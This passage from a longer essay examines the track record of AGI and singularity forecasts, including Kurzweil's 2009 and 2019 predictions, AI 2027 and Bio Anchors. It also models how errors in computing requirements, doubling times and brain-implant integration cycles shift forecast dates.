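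Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 others put the event 16 to 25 years away. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the pair had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, taking it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

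| Group | Date 10–25 years ahead | Date more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People who were trying to build AGI were the most likely to think it was one or two decades away. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought success was near. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and it gives no reason to trust either group's dates.

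Some also suspect that forecasters choose dates they can hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who expected people to copy their minds onto computers predicted this would happen around the year they themselves turned seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to this law, favourable predictions tend to fall at the latest date still within the forecaster's lifetime.

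Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the Maes-Garreau law does not describe most forecasters, though it may describe the few colleagues Maes had in mind. The 22% figure doesn't depend on the column Armstrong and Sotala misread.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

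Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity is still in the future, but we can check many of his nearer predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong had volunteers rate the statements about 2009 on a scale from true to false. He later repeated the exercise for 2019, and Slashdot reported the results.

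| Year predicted | Who judged | Statements | True or weakly true | Undecided or partly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of their individual judgements, which numbered 531 from the nine volunteers and 3,078 for 2019. *Futurist predictions* scored Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found only 7% accurate.

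Much of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' comes from the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marks this as correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets, and one of his examples is a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. A reader in 1999 would probably have imagined something else. The volunteers were told to judge each statement by what it would have meant to such a reader, and *Assessing Kurzweil* records that they were to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt. This standard is demanding, but a forecast is of little use if people can only make sense of it afterwards.

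The volunteers did not record how many of the failures later came true. In his own count for 2009, Kurzweil called 12 predictions, or 8%, "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two. In an earlier self-assessment of 108 predictions, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he put 13 in this category and described two more as ten years off. One prediction that came true late was that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012.

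Kurzweil argues that small delays shouldn't count against him. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If none does until 2033, he will lose the bet, but he says his vision will still have been essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is reasonable for a forecast made 27 years ahead, but less so for one made ten years ahead, where a four-year delay is 40% of the horizon.

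To correct the 2045 date, we would need to know how his delays depend on how far ahead he predicts. If everything comes ten years later than he predicts, the Singularity moves to 2055. If everything takes twice as long, it moves to 2085, which is 80 years after his 2005 book instead of 40. The fall in his score from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019 might mean that his delays grow with the forecast horizon. But the 2019 predictions may have been harder, and the volunteers who judged the 2009 predictions allowed two extra years, while those who judged the 2019 predictions allowed none.

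The five predictions that the volunteers assessing Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 unanimously marked as false were all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and artificial environments that people can feel. One reader commented on the scores that Kurzweil's software predictions had done much better than those on hardware and biology, since speech recognition and machine translation had become good just in time. His 2029 date depends mostly on software, while his 2045 date also requires machines that connect to the body.

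### Whether the remaining time shrinks

When a predicted date has not yet passed, we can check whether the forecaster keeps moving it. Each time they state a date, we subtract the current year to get the remaining time. If the date stays the same, the remaining time shrinks by one year every year. If the remaining time stays the same, the date is moving one year later every year, as in the joke about human-level AI. If the remaining time grows, the date is moving later by more than one year every year.

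| Forecaster and event | Earlier date | Years remaining | Later date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, the Singularity | 2045 (stated in 2005) | 40 | 2045 (in 2024) | 21 |
| Legg, human-level AI | 2028 (in 2011) | 17 | 2028 (in 2023) | 5 |
| Kurzweil, life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | 2011 (in 2001) | 10 | 2029 (in 2016) | 13 |
| AI Impacts surveys, human-level AI | 2061 (in 2016) | 45 | 2060 (in 2022) | 38 |
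| AI Impacts surveys, human-level AI | 2060 (in 2022) | 38 | 2047 (in 2023) | 24 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | About 2031 (in early 2025) | About 6 | October 2032 (in July 2026) | About 6 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 (in April 2025) | About 3 | About 2030 (in November 2025) | 4 to 5 |

Kurzweil and Legg pass the test for AI because they have kept the same dates, but keeping a date is not evidence that it is right. Kurzweil fails the test on life expectancy. In 2001 he expected that by 2011 medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining lives every year, but by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. *Futurist predictions* points out that the date was postponed by more than a year for each year that passed.

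AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median date stayed about the same between 2016 and 2022, as it should if people learn nothing new. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

However, these dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, the combined answer for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2116, which is 69 years after the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The difference is much larger than the 13-year revision, so we shouldn't treat either date as a precise measurement of what researchers believe.

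Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date much earlier in the years before 2025. Since early 2025 it has moved later about as fast as time has passed, so the remaining time is almost unchanged. Their question has the unusual requirement that the system be able to assemble a complicated model car as well as pass a difficult Turing test, so progress in language models alone would not be enough.

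A predicted date can move later without the forecaster being biased. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median wait of 20 years. In 2026 she predicts 2046. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, she should predict 2056. Her first forecast was still sound, even though the expected wait is as long as before. There was a 29% chance that human-level AI would arrive within those ten years, and she would then have had no date to revise, so we see her revisions only in the cases where it has not yet arrived.

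The test gives stronger evidence over longer periods. If the median remaining wait is always 20 years, the chance of waiting more than 60 years is one in eight. Sixty-one years have passed since Simon expected machines to be able to do any work within 20 years. A forecaster who had kept giving a median of 20 years since then would have been biased or unlucky.

### AI 2027 and how it compares with events

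*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, makes predictions that we can already check. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research, and is superhuman at nearly everything by the end of that year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028.

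AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the scenario with events. Overall, measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace from the scenario's publication onward, the superhuman programmer would arrive after 35 months instead of 23, in about March 2028. The final stage would come after 49 months instead of 32, in about May 2029. Later events would be delayed more, with the first one year late and the last about a year and a half.

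The 65% combines measures that went very differently. One of the graders wrote in a reply to Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that revenue at AI companies is now ahead of the scenario. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17%. The grader said this was mostly because the graders had changed their minds about how large the speed-up was, not how fast it was growing. They made their original estimate before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. AI Futures Project now thinks that its figure for early 2025 was too high and that the speed-up only reached about that level late in the year, so part of the apparent slowness comes from overestimating the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

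Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI Futures Project's predictions themselves. They had an interest in a good score, so their finding that progress was slower than they had predicted is more credible. Kokotajlo also has a good earlier record. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year description of AI up to 2026, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checked 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. The reviewer judged 19 completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 completely wrong. Five of the wrong ones were among the 16 predictions for 2024, the latest year checked.

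Progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, while researchers in the AI Impacts surveys moved their dates earlier. These findings are compatible because the two groups started far apart. The scenario had superhuman AI by the end of 2027, and the researchers surveyed in 2022 put human-level AI around 2060. If the truth lies somewhere in between, the scenario's date should move later and the researchers' date earlier. The forecasters in the previous section who underestimated AI's test scores had also expected slow progress. In 2025, forecasters instead overestimated that year's scores, although Epoch AI advises them as a group not to change their views much because of it.

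These revisions are weaker evidence than outcomes. Once Deep Blue beat Kasparov, anyone could calculate Simon's error. Thousands of researchers bringing a date forward by 13 years shows that their opinion has changed, but their earlier forecast may have been closer to the truth. They were also reacting to the same few products, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than thousands of separate observations. Part of the change could also come from who replied, since the 2022 and 2023 respondents were not all the same people.

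Revisions can also reverse quickly. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median later, and in April 2026 he and his colleagues moved their dates earlier again, as the length of the tasks that AI could complete grew faster than before. Someone who adjusted the 2045 date after each announcement would have moved it later and then earlier within six months, before any of the forecast dates had arrived.

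## How exponential hardware growth changes the effect of an error

Kurzweil calculated his 2045 date, so we can work out how far it moves if one of his inputs is wrong. If he underestimated the amount of computing needed, the date moves later by a fixed number of years, often fewer than people expect, whereas overestimating the rate of improvement lengthens all the remaining time in proportion.

### The date at which computing reaches a requirement

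Suppose a fixed sum of money buys C₀ calculations per second in year t₀, and the amount it buys doubles every d years. In year t it will buy

C(t) = C₀ · 2^((t − t₀)/d)

If a technology needs R calculations per second, it becomes affordable in the year T when C(T) = R. Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

T = t₀ + d · log₂(R/C₀)

The term log₂(R/C₀) is the number of doublings still needed. If the money buys 10 units today and the technology requires 80, three doublings will take six years at two years each.

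If the forecaster has underestimated R by a factor of 1,000, computing must double about ten more times, whatever the original estimate, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. This moves the date 25 years later if computing doubles every 2.5 years, 10 years later if it doubles every year, and only about 4.3 years later if it grows fivefold a year. Someone prone to exponential growth bias might expect an error that large to make the forecast useless.

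Kurzweil (2001) relies on this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* when he discusses how much computation a brain does. He says that a hundredfold error shifts his dates by about six years, and that even much larger errors shift them by relatively few years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at ten thousand to a hundred thousand times his figure. If they are right, reaching his hardware milestones would take 13 to 17 more doublings than he assumed. That adds 13 to 17 years at one doubling a year, or 23 to 28 years at the rate AI chips have improved since 2023.

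An error in the doubling time, d, multiplies the wait. If a technology needs 30 doublings from 2026, it becomes affordable in 2056 at one doubling a year and in 2086 at one every two years. Underestimating the requirement a thousandfold would move the first date only to 2066. For a technology just four doublings away, the error in the requirement matters more, because it still adds ten years while halving the rate of progress adds four. Kurzweil's threshold was more than fifty doublings away when he named 2045, so the doubling time matters most for his date.

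### Kurzweil's date from his own figures

In 2005 Kurzweil said that the price-performance of information technology was doubling about every year. He said personal computers of the time could do a little over 10⁹ calculations per second, and his Singularity requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶. That is a 10¹⁷-fold increase, or about 56 doublings, which would take until 2061 at one a year. Reaching it by 2045 would require an average doubling time of about eight and a half months.

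He gets the earlier date by assuming that the doubling time itself shrinks. In his 2001 essay he plotted 49 machines and found that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. His explanation is that people use computers to learn how to build better ones. If W is their accumulated knowledge and spending on computing stays constant, W grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially at rate n, then

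dW/dt = k · e^(nt) · W, so ln W = (k/n) · e^(nt) + constant

and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The formula he fitted to the machines has this form:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's projection has a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000, 0.9 in 2026 and 0.7 in 2045. It forecasts that $1,000 will buy computing power equal to that of all human brains in 2049, four years after the singularity date in his 2005 book.

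The book's figures also mix two ways of counting. AI Impacts gives Kurzweil's estimate for the computing power built each year in the early 2030s as 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ calculations per second. The lower figure assumes ordinary processors, and the higher one adds specialised chips and idle computers on the internet. Kurzweil uses the lower figure when he says that the early 2030s will bring only parity with human brains. To reach his figure for 2045 from that starting point, computing power would have to double about every five months. Starting from the higher figure, it would have to double every eight months, which fits his formula.

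Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2020. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. With 16-bit operations, a thousand dollars therefore bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, roughly a hundredth of what Kurzweil had expected five years earlier. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, they will reach his figure around 2038.

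This comparison is rough, because Kurzweil didn't say how many bits a calculation has. If we count 4-bit operations, which recent AI chips can do, the shortfall is about thirtyfold. The average also includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google's best chip in the data delivered about two and a half times as much computation per dollar, but none of these adjustments closes the gap.

The table gives the year in which a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, for several constant doubling times.

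| Doubling time | Starting from 10⁹ in 2005 | Starting from 9 × 10¹³ at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 years, about what 2045 required | 2045 | 2054 |
| 1 year, Kurzweil's rate in 2005 | 2061 | 2066 |
| 1.7 years, AI chips since 2023 | 2101 | 2094 |
| 2.5 years, a wider set of graphics chips in earlier data | 2146 | 2126 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, which found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Kurzweil's formula requires the doubling time to fall below one year and keep falling, but both of these are longer than two years. His forecast has the same weakness as von Foerster's population curve, because both depend on the growth rate continuing to rise.

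The choice of threshold, which already moved Kurzweil's own date by more than ten years, matters even more at today's slower rate. He assumes that the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, so matching all human brains would require a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, that would happen around 2043. Kurzweil's 2045 threshold is a billion times higher, which would take another 30 doublings, or 51 years. A reader who thinks parity is enough could therefore accept the slower trend and still expect the singularity close to 2045.

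### A test on 53 technologies

All of these dates are based on the assumption that an exponential trend continues at a constant rate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested that assumption on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

Farmer and Lafond imagined a forecaster in some past year who knows only the last six annual costs and assumes the average percentage fall over those years will continue. They repeated this for every possible starting year and for horizons of up to 20 years, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

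They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from getting the rate of progress wrong. With m = 5, the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years. At 20 years they are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from the wrong rate. The actual errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, though they were larger overall because a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next.

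Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted, so a forecaster using this method would have named dates that were somewhat too early. They caution that they had much less data and fewer technologies at these horizons, and they don't convert the bias into an average delay in years.

Their choice of technologies may hide part of the delay. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would fade. On the other hand, they used only six years of data for each forecast, and their errors shrank when they used longer records.

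We can also use the model to estimate how large errors in dates can be. If we apply its fuller version to a 20-year forecast made from the complete records, the typical error in cost is a factor of about three for solar panels and about six for transistors. But transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, compared with about 10% for solar panels, so the typical error in time is less than four years for transistors and about twelve years for solar panels. A fast trend makes the date more certain even when the cost is harder to predict.

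The study by Meng and colleagues found that six energy technologies had improved faster than simple models predicted. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts are broader evidence because they cover more technologies and several decades. But their main test only covers forecasts up to 20 years ahead, half the horizon of Kurzweil's forecast, so the slight bias towards early dates is only weak evidence about 2045.

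### How fast computing is growing now

A forecaster using the formula today has to choose among several growth rates, because "computing" can mean what a dollar buys, what the whole world buys, or what a single company uses to train a model.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Delay from a thousandfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 17 years |
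| Computing power of all AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months | 4.3 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency in running models | About 3 times | 8 months | 6.3 years |

The first three rates are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The fourth is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used the prices companies charged for running models between April 2024 and October 2025. It measured how fast the cost of reaching a given test score fell, then separated the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware.

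The rate for performance per dollar is an average over an uneven period, and Epoch AI's range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch finds that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The pace was similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but does about 200 times the work, a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years. Programs may benefit less, because memory has improved more slowly than calculation, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

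Training computation has grown much faster than performance per dollar because companies keep spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5 times a year. Multiplying that by the yearly gain of 1.49 times from better chips gives about 5.2, which accounts for all of the fivefold yearly growth in training computation. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch's data rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025.

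Spending can't grow like this for long. For total computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year while chips improve 1.49-fold, spending has to grow by about 68% a year. Starting from about $196 billion in 2025, it would exceed $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, before 2040. Growth has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023.

Power and construction may set a limit earlier. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and one that size takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre has as much computing power as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site slightly more than doubles each year, so training runs can grow fivefold a year only if they also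 last longer, use several sites or take a larger share of each one. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks current trends will probably continue through 2030.

If spending levels off, an error in the estimate of how much computation is needed shifts the forecast date by much more. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times as much computation as today's largest training run. A forecaster who extrapolates fivefold annual growth will expect it in 2035. But suppose growth continues at that pace only until 2031, which covers the first factor of a thousand, and then slows to the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves. The second factor of a thousand then takes 17 years instead of 4.3, and the date becomes 2048. The forecast was 13 years too early even though it used the right requirement and the right growth rate for 2026.

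Better algorithms lower R while better chips raise C, so their rates of improvement multiply. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, the combined growth is about 4.5 times a year, which would cover a factor of a thousand in under five years even with constant spending. But *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of reaching scores that models had already reached. It also found that the larger models and longer reasoning needed for higher scores offset, and sometimes more than offset, the savings.

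### Whether software keeps pace

Human-level AI needs both enough computing power and a program that can think, so it arrives when the later of the two does. People who forecast it from hardware trends therefore have to say how far software will lag behind hardware.

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes several forecasts of when human-level AI would follow sufficient hardware. In 1988 the computer scientist David Waltz expected hardware equal to the brain in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, gave a 50% chance that the software would follow within ten years of sufficient hardware. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, argued in 2012 that software would not lag far behind hardware and expected human-level AI not much later than the 2030s.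 Shane Legg predicted 2028, taking into account progress in neuroscience and AI as well as hardware. Legg was Hutter's doctoral student, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent researchers would be.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing hardware to match a human brain by 2020 and the software to follow about ten years later, by 2029. He reasoned that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year and that researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He thought they would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but neuroscientists still don't have such a model of the human brain in 2026. AI Impacts points out that he argued only that software would develop fast, without measuring its progress in years or comparing it with hardware.

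Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves rejected this reasoning in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They saw three ways to obtain the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. They argued that detailed understanding comes through irregular discoveries, and that copying a brain requires much of the same understanding because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. They expected both brain science and AI research to slow as each new step became harder, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

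We can include the brake in the formula by letting the requirement, R, grow. Suppose computing doubles every year, but researchers keep discovering new difficulties that double R every two years. The gap then closes by only half a doubling a year, so a ten-year wait becomes twenty years. If new difficulties doubled R every year, the gap would never close.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* objects that Allen's article gives no measure of how fast either field is moving. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, we can't rule out arrival by a specific year without knowing both the distance and the speed. The philosopher David Chalmers distrusted extrapolation from hardware because the algorithms seemed so hard to find, but he still thought human-level AI was more likely than not this century.

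Most of the progress since 2020 has come by the third of Allen and Greaves's routes. Researchers built language models by applying general learning methods to far more data and computation, without a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves correctly predicted that brain science would not deliver the software on Kurzweil's schedule, but this mattered less than they thought, and they wrongly expected AI research to remain slow.

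Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, while training computation has grown fivefold a year. If each equal gain on the index requires several times as much computation as the one before, progress will still slow once computation grows more slowly. But the index's scale is arbitrary, so a straight line on it doesn't prove that real ability grows steadily.

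Chalmers was right to doubt that hardware alone would be enough, since recent gains from algorithms are larger than gains from cheaper chips. Algorithms have improved quickly, though he feared they would be the slow part. Legg and Hutter were right that software would make rapid use of new hardware. Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so it is still unknown whether the lag is short enough for Legg's date of 2028.

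One well-known forecast shows how an error about software can make a date too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used biological comparisons, such as the computation of the brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when companies could afford it. Her forecast, known as Bio Anchors, centred on the 2050s. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judges its premises "impressively correct" and its conclusion twenty years too late.

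Algorithmic progress is the most likely source of the error. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed halves in less than eight months. Suppose the computation needed is 30 doublings more than companies can afford, and the amount they can afford grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The gap closes in about 17 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and in about 10 at the faster rate.

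*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the hard part was estimating the computation needed for human-level AI and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten instead suspects that social pressure largely determined the answer in advance. If so, a better figure for algorithms would only have led to an adjustment elsewhere to keep the date respectable. The claim that she was twenty years out compares her date with newer forecasts, because the event hasn't happened yet.

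### What happens if software comes late

Hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the software. If computing power doubles every year and the software arrives ten years late, it will have about a thousand times as much computing power to run on as it would have had on time. A company that could have afforded one human-level system could then run a thousand, or run fewer of them much faster. The delay to the first system might therefore shorten the stages that follow.

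Kurzweil's dates illustrate this, because he calculated 2045 for the Singularity from hardware. If human-level AI came in 2039 instead of 2029 and hardware stayed on his schedule, the hardware would still reach his threshold for the Singularity in 2045. The gap between the two events would shrink from sixteen years to six.

This is too generous if some of those sixteen years must still pass after human-level AI arrives, however fast the hardware is. Suppose more computation speeds up only half of the sixteen years of work. With a thousand times as much computation, that half shrinks from eight years to a few days, but the other eight years remain. A ten-year delay to human-level AI then delays the Singularity by only two years. If computation speeds up just a tenth of the work, the Singularity comes more than eight years late. Extra computation can't shorten work that has to wait for people,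 such as approving a result or running a medical trial.

The size of the surplus also depends on the doubling time. At the current rate of improvement, chip performance per dollar grows about 54-fold in ten years, not a thousandfold. Companies are spending so much on chips because they expect AI to pay off, so they might buy fewer if it disappointed them. A long delay in software could therefore slow hardware growth too.

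A delay caused by hardware creates no surplus. If chip factories fall behind, or if human-level AI needs a thousand times more computation than expected, the extra years of hardware growth provide only enough computation for the first system. The effect of a late human-level AI on a singularity date therefore depends on why it was late.

### Stretching a date

A simpler way to correct for lateness is to lengthen the wait by a fixed percentage, such as 30%, though no study supports that exact figure. In 2005, Kurzweil forecast the Singularity for 2045, 40 years away. Adding 30% makes the wait 52 years and moves the date to 2057. If we count from 2026 instead, the remaining 19 years become about 25, which moves the date to 2051.

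The two dates differ by about six years because the first method also stretches the 21 years between 2005 and 2026, even though we can already check what happened in them. If Kurzweil's forecast were exactly on schedule today, that period would add no delay. The difference becomes unreasonably large as the forecast date gets closer. If everything were still on schedule in 2044, with one year to go, counting from 2005 would still give 2057, while counting from 2044 would add less than four months.

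Counting from 2026 is right only if we also use what we know about 2026. It would be a mistake to stretch the remaining 19 years as though Kurzweil's hardware forecast were on schedule, when a thousand dollars buys far less computation than he expected. The better procedure is to put today's value into the formula as C₀, count the doublings still needed, and then stretch the time they will take:

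T = 2026 + 1.3 · d · log₂(R/C₀)

A 30% stretch is then the same as a doubling time 30% longer than expected. If hardware was expected to double every year, the 40 doublings remaining to Kurzweil's threshold take 52 years instead of 40, which moves the date from 2066 to 2078. For a requirement only ten doublings away, the same stretch adds three years.

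## How long it would take to merge people with machines

Kurzweil calculated the date 2045 from the growth of computing, but the event he expects that year is a merger of people and machines. Engineers can test a new chip in days, but they have to put a brain implant in people and wait to find out whether it is safe. The merger could therefore come long after the computers are ready.

A slow merger would not delay every kind of singularity. Good's ultraintelligent machine needs no link to a brain, and neither do most of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence or the computer that Kurzweil expects to pass a Turing test by 2029.

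### The merger Kurzweil describes

Kurzweil expects a physical link between brains and computers. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that brain-computer interfaces will ultimately be nanobots, robots the size of molecules that will enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels, without surgery. Communications of the ACM gives the late 2030s as his date for nanobots in the bloodstream. He told WNYC Studios that the non-biological part of our intelligence will come to predominate. When Science Friday asked him about 2045, he described awareness that takes in both the brain and the cloud.

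Nobody has built such nanobots. C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* points out that no existing device can travel through the brain to make people more intelligent, and that today's interfaces help patients rather than enhance healthy people. Those interfaces mostly use surgically implanted electrodes, and they provide the only real record of how fast people and machines can be joined.

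### How the length of each cycle affects the date

An *integration cycle* is one round of building a machine, testing it, putting it to use with people and learning enough to build the next. Suppose the first cycle takes 8 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total after n cycles is then

8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

The total time approaches 16 years but never reaches it, however many cycles there are. Von Foerster's population curve reached infinity by a fixed date for the same reason.

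Suppose that no cycle can be shorter than 2 years. Each cycle from the third onward then adds 2 years, so the total after n cycles, where n is at least 2, is 8 + 2n years, which grows without limit.

| Cycles completed | Years if each cycle halves | Years if no cycle is shorter than 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 18 |
| 10 | Just under 16 | 28 |
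| 20 | Just under 16 | 48 |

Kurzweil also leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. If the cycles began in 2029 and kept halving, engineers could complete any number of them by 2045, but with the two-year floor they could complete only four.

The floor therefore matters only if the merger needs many cycles. Three cycles take 14 years with or without the floor, but ten take 12 years longer with it. Nobody knows how many cycles it would take to get from today's implants to a cortex connected to the cloud, and this is probably the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

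### Brain implants since 2004

Researchers began implanting electrodes in monkeys' brains in the 1950s, according to the review *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface*. In 2004 Matthew Nagle, an American paralysed from the neck down, became the first participant in the BrainGate trials. Surgeons placed 96 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement, and he learned to move a cursor by thinking about moving his hand. By 2021 only 14 people had received BrainGate implants.

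Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's published figures, counts three people implanted in 2024 and 21 by late January 2026. In November 2026 the company reported more than 30 and said the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, the kind of larger study that the FDA requires before a company can sell a device. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), the trial's participants are a limited number of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

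Synchron, another American company, avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh tube with electrodes through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Paradromics, also American, places more than 400 electrodes in the brain to restore speech.

| Device | People implanted | Electrodes | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | 14 by 2021 | 96 in the first implant | Academic research |
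| Neuralink N1 | More than 30 | 1,024 | FDA has allowed a pivotal trial |
| Synchron Stentrode, first version | 10 | 16 | Early trials finished |
| Synchron Stentrode, second version | Some, number not published | Fewer than the first version | Company has paused recruitment |
| Paradromics Connexus | First long-term participant in June 2026 | More than 400 | Early feasibility study, 10 people planned |

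Brain implants have helped patients a great deal, but their data rates show that they are still far from merging people with machines. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* describes how a 68-year-old woman whose speech most people can't understand used the Paradromics device to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Neuralink's implant, the best known, has given paralysed people roughly what a mouse and keyboard give everyone else. Neuralink says an able-bodied person using a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits per second, and that several of its participants have reached this range. Some have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements.

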